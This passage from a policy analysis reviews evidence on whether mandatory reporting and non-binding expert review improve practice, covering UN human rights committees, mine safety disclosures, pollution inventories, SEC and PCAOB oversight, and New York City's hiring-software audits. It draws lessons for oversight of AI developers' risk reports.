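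Simmons and Creamer used a *marginal structural model*, which medical statisticians developed to study patients whose treatment changes with their health. The method estimates how likely each state was to have the reviews it had. It then gives more weight to states whose review history was unlikely, such as a state that was very likely to report but didn't.

In an invented example of how the weights work, 100 of 200 states have an institution. An institution raises a state's score by 1, and a review raises it by 0.2. This year, 80% of the states with an institution have a review, compared with 20% of those without one. Each state's weight is 1 divided by the probability that a state in its group (with or without an institution) has the same review status.

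| Group | States | Average score | Weight of each state | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution, review | 80 | 1.2 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |
| Institution, no review | 20 | 1.0 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 100 |
| No institution, review | 20 | 0.2 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 100 |
| No institution, no review | 80 | 0.0 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |

Without weights, the states with a review average 1.0 and the others 0.2, so a review appears to add 0.8. With weights, institutions are equally common in both groups. The averages become 0.7 and 0.5, and the difference is 0.2, the true effect. Because the weights make the groups comparable, the researcher doesn't have to hold the institution constant in the final comparison, so the estimate still includes any benefit of an earlier review that came through a new institution.

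The real model estimated the chance of a review from many more characteristics, including income, population, democracy, recent moves towards democracy, the share of human rights treaties the state had ratified, how many of its neighbours reported, its previous protection score and its own history of reviews. States were much more likely to report if they had a national human rights institution, had agreed to let individuals complain to the committee, or had neighbours that reported. Simmons and Creamer then compared protection scores two years after each review, because governments rarely change their laws and police quickly.

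### The size of the estimated effect

States with one additional review had protection scores about 0.235 higher, on average, than states without it. If reviews had no effect, an estimate this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The estimate for a single review, not accounting for the state's history, was 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero and was indistinguishable from zero in some other versions of the model.

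For comparison, Simmons and Creamer note that Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was purging the police and military leadership. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 over the same period, after the Orange Revolution brought the opposition to power. An extra review thus appears to raise a state's score about as much as a year of serious political reform. Simmons and Creamer call the effect modest and think this makes it more believable.

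The effect looks less modest when added up over several reviews. If every additional review were worth 0.235, a state with four more reviews than a similar neighbour would end up 0.94 ahead. Argentina gained only 0.63 from 2004 to 2013. A committee that questions officials for less than ten hours every four years seems unlikely to produce that much improvement. Either the benefit shrinks after the first few reviews, or the estimate also reflects something else about governments that keep returning for review.

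Simmons and Creamer conclude that repetition matters most. They argue that the committee's recommendations become more detailed with each round, that its members learn what is difficult in a particular country, and that a government finds it harder to go back on promises it has repeated in public. These explanations are plausible, but the two estimates are weak evidence that later reviews help more. The estimate of 0.150 is barely distinguishable from zero statistically, so its margin of error is nearly 0.150, which is larger than the 0.085 gap between the two estimates. The estimates are stronger evidence that reviews help at all.

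### How much hidden difference would undo the result

Weighting can adjust only for what researchers have measured. A new interior minister determined to reform the police may also insist that the country submit its overdue report. Scores would then rise after the review even if the committee's advice had no influence. No database records how determined ministers are, although Simmons and Creamer included several rough substitutes, such as the number of treaties a state had ratified.

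They therefore tested how large such a hidden advantage would have to be to undermine their result, by assuming that states with reviews would have scored somewhat higher anyway, for reasons outside the model, and recalculating the effect for larger and larger advantages. The effect of an additional review remained statistically significant at the 5% level until the hidden advantage reached about 0.1, and at the 10% level with an advantage of up to 0.16. Beyond these points the best estimate is still positive, but it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero at those levels.

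Simmons and Creamer find this reassuring. They describe 0.1 as a bit less than a third of the effect, although it is about 43% of 0.235. But 0.1 is small, roughly half of what Ukraine gained in one year from a change of government. The test rules out a trivial selection effect, but an ordinary one might still explain the result, because governments that willingly face a UN committee every four years could easily differ by that much from governments that don't.

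### What the score shows about torture

A protection score comes much closer to measuring changes in harm than anything in a government's own report, because it rates what happened to people. But it combines several kinds of abuse, so a state could raise its score by ending disappearances while its police beat as many suspects as before. The score also doesn't count torture victims, so 0.235 can't be converted into a number of people spared.

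Simmons and Creamer chose the broad score over a better-known one that rates only torture, partly because the committee also asks about killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention. They also chose it because human rights monitors have become stricter. An act that nobody recorded as an abuse in 1988 might count as one in 2014, so a country that improved could appear not to have changed. Fariss's model corrects for this. Simmons and Creamer also ran the analysis with the torture score and put it in an appendix.

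Evidence on torture would be a problem even for a perfect statistical model, because torturers hide what they do and often act without orders from the national government. Reviews might also make a country look worse by encouraging campaigners to search for previously uncounted victims, in which case the true benefit would be larger than the estimate.

### The women's rights convention

In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2018) studied the cumulative effect of reviews under the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women and found that self-reporting had a significant positive effect on women's rights. According to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, from the University of Pennsylvania's law school, they read all 621 reports that states filed between 1982 and 2014 and scored them for candour, data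 and attention to the committee's earlier advice. Richer and larger states were more likely to report in any given year.

A similar result under a second treaty makes it less likely that the torture finding was due to chance. It does less to rule out selection, because a reforming government would probably file both reports and improve both records. The same researchers also designed both studies, using the same general approach, so any mistake in the approach could affect both.

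Other researchers have found some evidence that campaigners matter. Gaudio and Welch (2025), in *International Human Rights Law and Women's Access to Abortion*, studied states that had ratified the convention's Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that lets individuals bring complaints to the committee. Their statistical models supported their expectation that ratification would go with more liberal abortion rights where women were active in civil society. They tested the effect of ratification, not reporting, but their result fits the view that an international commitment works mainly when people at home can use it.

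### Better reports, or easier questions

In their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons found that states' reports had generally grown more candid and responsive. But candour stopped rising in recent reports on children's rights and on civil and political rights, and reports on civil and political rights remained the least responsive.

The improvements are in the reports, and part of the gain in responsiveness may come from the simplified reporting procedure, in which a government receives the committee's questions in advance and its answers count as its report. A government reporting this way can hardly avoid writing about the committee's concerns. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge that the procedure reinforced the trend in the 2010s, but the trend began earlier, so the procedure can't account for all of it.

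### Shadow reports and newspapers

Campaigners take part in these reviews, as we would expect if reviews work by helping domestic groups press for change. Between 2007 and 2014, the Committee Against Torture typically received more than five shadow reports for each state report, and in most years local groups sent more of them than international organisations did. Under the women's convention, groups sent 1,026 shadow reports on 182 state reports in the same period, and about a third of the shadow reports came from domestic organisations.

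Governments with worse records of torture attracted more shadow reports. Whether the government's own report was honest made almost no difference, which suggests that campaigners were responding to the abuse itself rather than to attempts to hide it. But local groups were much more reluctant to write about governments that tortured systematically, and left those to international organisations. Domestic pressure is therefore likely to be weakest where people need it most. Some governments, including China's and Singapore's, have also objected that the committees rely too heavily on unverified outside accounts.

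Simmons and Creamer searched the three largest newspapers in each of fifteen Latin American countries for coverage of the torture committee. Coverage peaked in the year of a country's review and stayed above its earlier level the following year. Venezuela had reported to the committee only occasionally, and its newspapers almost never mentioned the committee until the country's 2014 review, when they published 25 articles. There was much less coverage in Brazil, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia, largely because those states had fewer reviews.

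The timing of the coverage is good evidence that the reviews caused it, since newspapers had little other reason to write about a committee in Geneva that year. But there was so little coverage that most voters could easily have missed it. Colombia's *El Tiempo*, which Simmons and Creamer consider a prolific source, published 18 articles on the convention in about twenty years, and 14 of them mentioned the committee's recommendations.

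### From recommendation to law

Simmons and Creamer searched the records of legislative debates in Chile, Argentina and Mexico for references to the convention and the committee. They found several laws that closely followed the committee's advice.

| Country | Committee's advice | Legislature's response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 2009: adopt the convention's definition of torture | Passed a law in November 2016 | About 7½ years |
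| Chile | End amnesties and time limits for torture | Debated the change but did not make it | No change by the time of the study |
| Argentina | 2004: create a national body to inspect prisons and investigate torture | Passed a law in November 2012 | 8 years |
| Mexico | 2012: strengthen the law on preventing, investigating and punishing torture | Passed a new law in June 2017 | About 4½ years |

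The Chilean record shows the link most clearly. Within months of the 2009 review, President Michelle Bachelet proposed a new definition of torture, citing the committee's recommendations as a reason. That bill failed, but ten left-wing deputies introduced another in 2014, again to comply with the recommendations, and Congress eventually passed it. The final law left out an article, also based on the committee's advice, that would have ruled out amnesties, pardons and time limits on prosecution for torture, after senators from both right and left objected to it.

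Argentina's legislators did nothing about the inspection body for years. After a related UN subcommittee visited in 2012, one senator urged colleagues to pass the bill quickly because the subcommittee would return. This looks like an effect of repeated review, although a visit to the country is stronger scrutiny than a meeting in Geneva.

Simmons and Creamer see the committee's recommendations as an opportunity for politicians who already wanted reform, and do not claim that the committee caused these laws. They chose Latin America because it had active campaigners, fairly free newspapers and relatively democratic institutions. The debates show that reviews can influence legislation in favourable conditions, but not how often this happens, because a search for mentions of the committee will mostly find cases in which someone paid attention to it.

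The laws also came too late to explain an improvement within two years of the review that recommended them. They could still help explain the cumulative result, since a state with a long history of reviews has had time to act on the early ones.

A new law counts as a change in practice, but it may not reduce harm. Mexican legislators referred to the women's convention and its committee more often than other legislators in the region. Yet discrimination and violence against women persisted in the first twenty years after Mexico ratified the convention.

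The Inter-American Court of Human Rights often cites the committees. In a case about Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation, it referred to 22 sets of their observations when considering whether the right to life protects embryos absolutely. It concluded that the treaty on civil and political rights does not give embryos absolute protection. The European Court of Human Rights also cites the committees, but less often.

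### How often states follow the advice

Researchers disagree about how often states do what the committees recommend. Creamer and Simmons reviewed the literature and found that most of it was descriptive. Studies judged success by different standards and often left it unclear whether the committee had contributed to it. A study by Christof Heyns and Frans Viljoen listed some recommendations that governments had flagrantly ignored and others that they had followed. Following recommendations, Egypt had released prisoners, Colombia had disbanded armed civilian groups, and Estonia had paid attention to the cultural rights of minorities. Other scholars have found that even rich democracies do not always follow the committees' advice.

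Much more research has tracked recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review, a separate UN process in which states review one another's human rights records. Creamer and Simmons regard it as a complement to the committees rather than a replacement, because the committees' members are experts and conduct a better dialogue. Critics worry about ritualism here too. Even a high rate of implementation would be hard to interpret, since a friendly government can recommend something its ally already plans to do.

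### Late reports and overloaded committees

Sceptics point out that many states report late or not at all. By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties to the torture convention had never filed a first report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 had at least one later report overdue, although this figure includes states whose deadlines had been officially revised to help the committee manage its workload. Together, these two groups made up 38% of the parties. By contrast, only five of the 188 parties to the women's convention had yet to file a first report in 2016.

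The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton expressed a common view when she wrote that the reports "often don't seem to lead to results that matter". Simmons and Creamer reply that this consensus was informal and untested. Eric Posner, a law professor, is among the critics who think the system is becoming too large to function as treaties multiply.

Creamer and Simmons found that states that had joined more treaties were more likely to report, and that filing one report did not make a state less likely to file the next. These findings are evidence against the complaint that joining many treaties causes reporting fatigue. Creamer and Simmons attributed most missing reports to a lack of administrative capacity. A state that can't produce a report still gets no benefit from the review.

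The Committee Against Torture has begun using other sources to review states that never filed a first report. Filing a report is not a reliable sign of good faith. Simmons and Creamer found that autocracies reported about as readily as democracies but often whitewashed their records. New democracies were much less likely to report, but when they did, their reports tended to be exceptionally good.

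Committee members are unpaid, and many have had other employers who could compromise their independence. By 2000, almost half of the members elected to the committees had been government employees. Critics have complained that the committees ask superficial questions and give advice that ignores local culture. Some committees have taken more than a year to respond to a report.

The committees were short of money even before 2019, when budget cuts made them fear they would have to cancel meetings. By then, the Committee on the Rights of the Child had dropped its procedure for following up on urgent recommendations between reports because it lacked the resources. A government that ignores the committee's advice may now hear nothing more about it until its next review, which could be years away.

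## Natural experiments on companies required to report

A government can put off reporting to a UN committee for years, so governments that report often may differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured. Companies have less choice when a law requires them to report. If the law exempts similar companies, researchers have a *natural experiment* in which they can compare the companies that must report with those that legislators exempted.

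The usual method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a new law requires companies listed on the stock market, but not private ones, to publish their accident records. Accidents per thousand workers then fall from 10 to 7 a year at the listed companies and from 12 to 11 at the private ones. The private companies improved by 1 without the requirement, perhaps because equipment got better, so we subtract that from the listed companies' improvement of 3. The estimated effect of the law is 2 fewer accidents a year per thousand workers.

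The two groups' different starting levels don't matter, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years and look for anything else that affected only one of them when the law took effect.

### Mine safety records in financial filings

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a clause to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law about banks and financial markets. The clause requires companies that own American mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to list their serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. An inspector who finds a danger so pressing that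 miners have to leave the area issues an *imminent danger order*, which an American company must announce to investors within four business days.

Hardly any of this information was new. Federal inspectors visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. Their agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, has posted its findings online since 2000, usually within a day of the inspection.

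Christensen, Floyd and colleagues tested whether repeating these facts in a financial report made mines safer, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), later published as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017). They identified 151 companies with the new duty, which owned an average of about 24 mines each, and compared those mines with all other American mines. They used records from 2002 to 2013 of injuries and citations (inspectors' formal findings that a mine broke a safety rule).

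| Outcome | Mines whose owners had the duty | Other mines | Estimated effect of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per hour of inspection | 2,726 | 23,533 | Down 11% |
| Serious injuries per hour worked | 2,168 | 8,321 | Down 13% |
| Coal produced per hour worked | Coal mines only, from 2006 | Coal mines only, from 2006 | Down 7.1% |

The study counted an injury as serious if it killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept them off work for at least a week. In one version of the model, the duty prevented about 0.2 serious injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time miners work in a year. That equals about one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 miners. This is a change in harm, and it followed from a law that required companies to repeat facts already in the public record.

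Christensen and colleagues estimated that the improvement came with a fall in output per hour that cost coal companies about 0.9% of their revenue, assuming a wage of $25 an hour and a coal price of $50 a ton. Their abstract and *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where three of them worked, give 0.9% as the fall in productivity, but the actual fall was about eight times larger.

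### Other explanations for the safer mines

Inspectors may have gone easier on listed companies once they knew that a severe citation would reach investors. But minor citations at those companies' mines fell, and they should have risen if inspectors had simply marked severe violations down to minor ones. Leniency also can't explain a drop in injuries, and the penalty for failing to report a serious injury, up to five years in prison, discourages managers from hiding one.

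Public anger after the disaster might have pushed listed companies to improve regardless of what the law required. To test this, Christensen and colleagues examined the response to two accidents in West Virginia that killed 14 miners in January 2006. Newspaper coverage and Google searches also rose sharply after those accidents, and Congress tightened the rules for every mine. The two groups of mines responded alike. They had also followed similar trends in the years before Dodd-Frank, and comparing only mines of similar size and type barely changed the results.

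After the law, listed companies did not sell their worst mines to private owners more often, even though doing so could have made their records look better. They became slightly more likely to close mines with very high injury rates, which protects the miners but isn't the same as making the mines safer.

The rest of Dodd-Frank is harder to rule out as a cause. It gave listed companies other new duties at around the same time, including shareholder votes on executive pay, and comparing listed and private owners can't fully separate the effects of those duties from the effects of the safety disclosures. But a vote on pay seems unlikely to prevent injuries underground. The estimate for injuries is more convincing than Simmons and Creamer's estimate for torture, because the companies did not choose when to start reporting and the researchers could count the people hurt.

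### Who read the filings

The same facts were already on the inspectors' website, so the effect must have come from who saw them in the companies' filings or from who had to report them. Few people visited the website, which ranked about 54,500th among American sites in 2015. It often listed a subsidiary as a mine's owner, so investors who wanted a company's full record had to work out which mines belonged to it. After the law, each company added up its own violations and reported them to people who already read its filings.

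Investors seem to have reacted to the announcements. Before the law, share prices hardly moved in the five trading days after an imminent danger order appeared online. Afterwards, when the company also had to announce the order, its shares fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market. Shares fell by about 2% within two days of a company's first announcement, and by about 0.55% after later ones. These averages are imprecise, and several are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The average fall in the two days after an announcement was 0.41%, or $41 million for a company worth $10 billion. For comparison, the inspectors' agency fined the whole industry $152 million in 2011.

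Mutual funds also sold more of a company's shares after an order if the company had announced the order. Funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible cut their holdings by about 16% more than other funds did. But they owned only about 0.3% of the average company's shares, too little to explain the fall in price.

The disclosures may have influenced senior managers as well as investors. Senior managers have to certify their company's financial reports, so they now sign a list of safety violations four times a year. Some may have been embarrassed, and others may not have previously known how their mines compared with a competitor's. Christensen and colleagues could not measure how much of the improvement came from managers' concern for their reputations.

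For AI developers, this suggests that who reads a report could matter as much as what it contains. Investors and customers can't react to SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk, because the summaries are confidential. The transparency reports are public, but on a developer's website they may attract as little attention as the mine inspectors' database did. Christensen and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for private companies, because part of the pressure probably came from the stock market.

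A bigger difference is that the mine owners repeated what a government inspector had found, and anyone who suspected an omission could check the agency's website. A developer's risk report mostly contains the developer's own judgement about tests it designed. The mine study is strong evidence for publishing independent findings where people will read them, but much weaker evidence for publishing self-assessments.

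### Emissions that fell on paper

The Toxics Release Inventory uses figures that companies supply themselves. Under a 1986 American law, factories, power stations and other industrial sites must report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. For 2010, almost 21,000 sites reported on about 650 chemicals, and total releases were 30% lower than in 2001, according to an account republished in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*.

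The 30% fall is much weaker evidence that reporting works than either of the safety gains in the mines, though it is larger than both. It is a comparison of the same industries at two dates, with no comparison group that was exempt from reporting. A recession had cut industrial production shortly before 2010, and some factories would have installed cleaner equipment anyway. The inventory also has no record of what sites released before they had to report.

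Another problem is that the figures are often estimates. Suppose a factory uses 100 tonnes of a solvent a year and its engineers assume that 2% evaporates, so it reports 2 tonnes of emissions. The next year they switch to a formula that assumes 1% evaporates, and report 1 tonne. Reported emissions have halved, but the factory is still releasing as much solvent as before. This is true even if the new formula is more accurate, as it may be.

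De Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA monitoring stations. Plants reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar drops.

A mismatch doesn't prove that a particular plant misreported, because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other factories, and the wind may carry a plant's emissions away from it. But if the reported reductions had all been real, the air around the monitors should have improved more consistently than it did.

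De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the figures. Under Benford's law, in many sets of measurements that range from very small to very large, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. If the monitors' readings have many low first digits, the plants' reported emissions should too. In *Null Compliance*, a study of a New York law on hiring software, Wright and colleagues (2024) cite the article among research that found fabricated or false data from regulated firms. But the digits alone can't show intent, because engineers who round their estimates or share a standard formula could also disturb the pattern.

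According to the EPA's description of its quality checks, its staff call sites that report the largest releases or the largest changes from the previous year, and some that report suspiciously low emissions of chemicals that evaporate easily. This resembles a very light expert review, and it should catch typing errors and some bad estimates. But the callers ask whether the numbers are right, not whether the factory could pollute less, so their questions can change a report without changing the factory.

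AI developers have even more room to improve a report in this way. For example, they could replace a crude risk estimate with a more careful argument for the same conclusion. Outsiders would need something like the EPA's monitors, such as their own tests of the model, to tell whether the risk had fallen.

### A reporting duty for power plants

Since 2010, the US has required industrial sites that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their greenhouse gas emissions to the EPA, which publishes them. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang compared power plants that had to report with plants that didn't, before and after the rule began. They estimated that the requirement reduced the reporting plants' carbon dioxide emission rates by 7%.

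The main threat to this estimate is that the threshold separates big emitters from small ones. Natural gas became much cheaper in the United States around the same time, and large coal-burning plants had more to gain from switching fuel or running less. If they would have reduced their emission rates faster than small plants anyway, the estimate would wrongly include that difference as an effect of the rule. A company with plants on both sides of the threshold could also have moved some generation to plants that didn't have to report, which would improve its published figures more than it reduced its total emissions. Finally, a plant that lowers its emission rate can still emit more in total if it produces more electricity.

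The estimate is still more informative than the 30% fall in toxic releases, because it accounts for changes that affected all power plants. It is also about the same size as the effects in the mining study. In studies with comparison groups, reporting duties seem to produce modest improvements of 7% to 13% when the public can read the results and connect them to a company, but these studies cover only two industries, which is too few to establish a general rule.

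### Securities regulators' comment letters

Unlike these duties, American securities law provides for a detailed expert reply to what the company wrote. A 2002 law, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. Accountants and lawyers on its staff read the filings and may send a *comment letter* asking the company to explain something, supply missing information or word it differently next time. They might ask, for example, why a company hasn't disclosed a risk that its chief executive mentioned in an interview. The company usually has ten business days to answer, and the exchange may go through several rounds. The SEC later publishes both sides of the correspondence.

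This resembles the reporting cycle in the example of the five scientists. A company may argue that the staff are wrong, and sometimes it persuades them.

The letters are non-binding in that a comment is a staff member's view, not an order, and ignoring it isn't an offence in itself. But the SEC can investigate a company whose filings it considers misleading, and can delay a sale of new shares until the company has answered its questions. Many large companies must also tell investors in their annual report about significant comments that have remained unresolved for more than 180 days. When a company makes a change the staff suggested, researchers therefore can't tell from its reply whether it was persuaded by the advice or wanted to avoid these consequences.

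The letters also make a poor natural experiment. The law requires the SEC to consider certain factors when it schedules reviews, including a major correction to a company's accounts or a volatile share price. A company that has just corrected its accounts is likely to be more careful the following year, whether or not it gets a letter. Simply comparing companies with and without letters could therefore overstate the letters' effect, a problem that randomised trials of inspection avoid.

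A successful comment letter usually produces a better filing. That is the system's purpose, since investors need accurate documents, but for the question of AI safety, a better filing is only a change in reporting. A company may respond to a letter by describing its cybersecurity more accurately, without improving the cybersecurity itself.

### Inspectors for auditors

The same 2002 law set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff who did the work. They examine how the auditors reached their conclusion as well as the conclusion itself, so inspections are a closer match than comment letters for how outside scientists would review a developer's risk report.

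The Board can inspect every American firm that audits listed companies, so no American firms can serve as a comparison group. But the Board must also inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and some governments barred its inspectors from working in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the Board could inspect with auditors it couldn't.

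The auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive the coming year, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed less *earnings management*, in which managers use their discretion over the accounts to make profits look better or steadier than they are. Lamoreaux found no such difference between the two groups of auditors before the inspections began.

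The main threat to this comparison is that governments that refused the inspectors differed from those that let them in. For instance, one country might have strengthened its own supervision of auditors in the same years. The two groups were similar beforehand, so a long-standing difference between countries is an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't rule out a later change.

Because auditors produce reports, it is also hard to tell whether the extra warnings reflect a change in their practice or only in what they report. An auditor might issue more warnings after examining clients more thoroughly, or after doing the same amount of work, to avoid criticism. The fall in earnings management suggests that the auditors did more than protect themselves, because it appears in the clients' accounts. An AI developer that feared its reviewers might similarly add warnings to its risk report without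 running more tests.

Lamoreaux compared auditors that the Board could inspect with those it could not, so the result includes the effect of expecting an inspection as well as any effect of the inspectors' advice. Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, used the delay between an inspection and the publication of its findings to study two effects separately. Shroff treated the inspection of a foreign auditor as a change in the quality of its clients' accounts, and the later publication as a change in how far investors trusted those accounts. Researchers could study AI developers in the same way if reviewers gave developers private feedback some months before publishing it. Any improvement before publication could not be a response to public criticism, although developers might be preparing for it.

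These inspections are even less like non-binding advice than comment letters are, because the Board can fine an audit firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. But one part of the system relies on publicity. When inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, the Board keeps the criticism private for a year and publishes it only if the firm hasn't dealt with the problem to the Board's satisfaction. A review body without the power to fine could use the same approach with AI developers, as long as it had the right to publish its criticism.

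### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, imposes a much weaker duty on employers that use software to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for racial and sex bias every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website and tell applicants about the software. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the results.

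The audit centres on an *impact ratio*. If the software advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the results. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers collected 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, counting two documents that employers supplied when asked. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had an audit report.

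The law may not have applied to some of the 95%. It covers software only if it replaces human judgement or carries a lot of weight in the hiring decision, and each employer decides whether its own use qualifies. If two employers use the same program, only one may need an audit because its recruiters rely more heavily on the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is disobeying the law or is outside its scope.

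The published audits fit Dye's prediction that companies with bad results will withhold them and look the same as companies that have no results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

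The penalties help explain why. An employer that posts nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if the city finds out. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and posting a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to file one.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many of the audits were also weak. Some used test data instead of data from real applicants, and many lacked information about applicants' race or sex.

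Missing data can make a tool look fairer than it is. In the example with a ratio of 0.8, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and the software rejected them all. If they were all women, only 40 of 150 women advanced, and the true ratio was about 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools might fall below 0.8 after accounting for applicants with missing data. They also noticed employers and auditors posting a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, so only people who had saved a copy could check whether a tool had become fairer.

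Some employers did change their hiring practices. One told Wright and colleagues that it used screening software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Nobody knows whether these changes reduced discrimination. The employers presumably went back to human recruiters, whom nobody has to audit for bias.

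Frontier developers can less easily claim that SB 53 doesn't apply to them, because computing power and revenue are much easier to establish than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. A missing transparency report would therefore be stronger evidence of noncompliance than a missing hiring audit.

### The official audit of the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and for the first two years it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review calling this enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City staff had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential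 problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department received very few complaints in those two years and didn't check whether the helpline was passing them on, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It also didn't consistently use its arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office. So even the companies that published an audit faced little risk that anyone competent would read it. The same could happen to the summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services.

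The Comptroller's report was itself an expert review of a public body. The department agreed to carry out most of its recommendations, including better handling of complaints, written procedures and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. Researchers who measured success by acceptance rate would count this as a good result before the department had inspected any more employers.

By November 2026 the department had become much more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decisions among the department's new priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But the city also had a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who had given the department more money and staff, and the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had built a reputation for tough enforcement at the Federal Trade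 Commission. Levine might have done the same without the Comptroller's report. With one city and no comparison group, it isn't possible to say how much the review contributed.

### Modern slavery statements

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires even less. A business that operates in the UK and has a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement on what it has done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its operations and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage. The Act lists topics that a statement may cover, such as staff training and checks on suppliers, but requires none of them. No public body has to read the statements and reply. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a missing statement, but the Act sets no fine.

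The director's signature is the feature most like the mining rule, since it makes a senior person take responsibility for the contents. But mine owners had to list specific violations that an inspector had already found, while a director who signs a slavery statement can choose what goes into it. Investors could use the citations to compare mining companies, but two slavery statements may have no information in common to compare.

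The turnover threshold could provide a natural experiment. Companies with a turnover of £35 million and £37 million are probably much alike, but only the larger ones have to report. Some of the smaller ones publish statements anyway because their customers ask for them, which would make the effect of the duty look smaller than it is. Harm would be even harder to measure, because forced labour often happens several suppliers away from the company that signs the statement, and the people responsible hide it. A company that starts looking may also find more cases than one that doesn't, so a rise in reported cases could reflect better detection rather than more forced labour.

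Researchers can more easily count how many companies publish a statement, or score how detailed the statements are. Both would measure changes in reports, which could differ greatly from changes in practice under this Act, because a company can meet its legal duty by stating that it has taken no steps.

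## Randomised trials of feedback, inspection and auditor independence

Even when a law decides which companies must report, those companies may already have been changing at a different rate from the exempt ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the treatment. Suppose they toss a coin for each of 200 clinics and send feedback to those that get heads. Some clinics have a keen manager and would have improved anyway, but the coin will put roughly half of those in each group. If the clinics that receive feedback improve more, either the feedback helped or the groups differed by chance, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

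Researchers have run randomised trials on separate parts of the reporting cycle. In medicine, they have tested non-binding feedback. In the Indian state of Gujarat, they changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. Other trials tested visits by inspectors who could order changes or impose fines, which gives some idea of how much effect feedback loses when nobody can enforce it.

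### Feedback that doctors can ignore

In *audit and feedback*, someone measures what doctors do, compares it with a professional standard and tells them the result. The doctors don't have to act on it, although in some trials the feedback came from a supervisor. They don't report on themselves, so these trials test the effect of reviewers' feedback without self-reporting.

Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, covers 292 randomised trials from before mid-2020 in the latest edition of its review *Audit and feedback* (2026). In 177 of them, researchers compared professionals who received feedback with others who didn't, and counted how often each group followed recommended practice. The median improvement with feedback was 2.7 percentage points.

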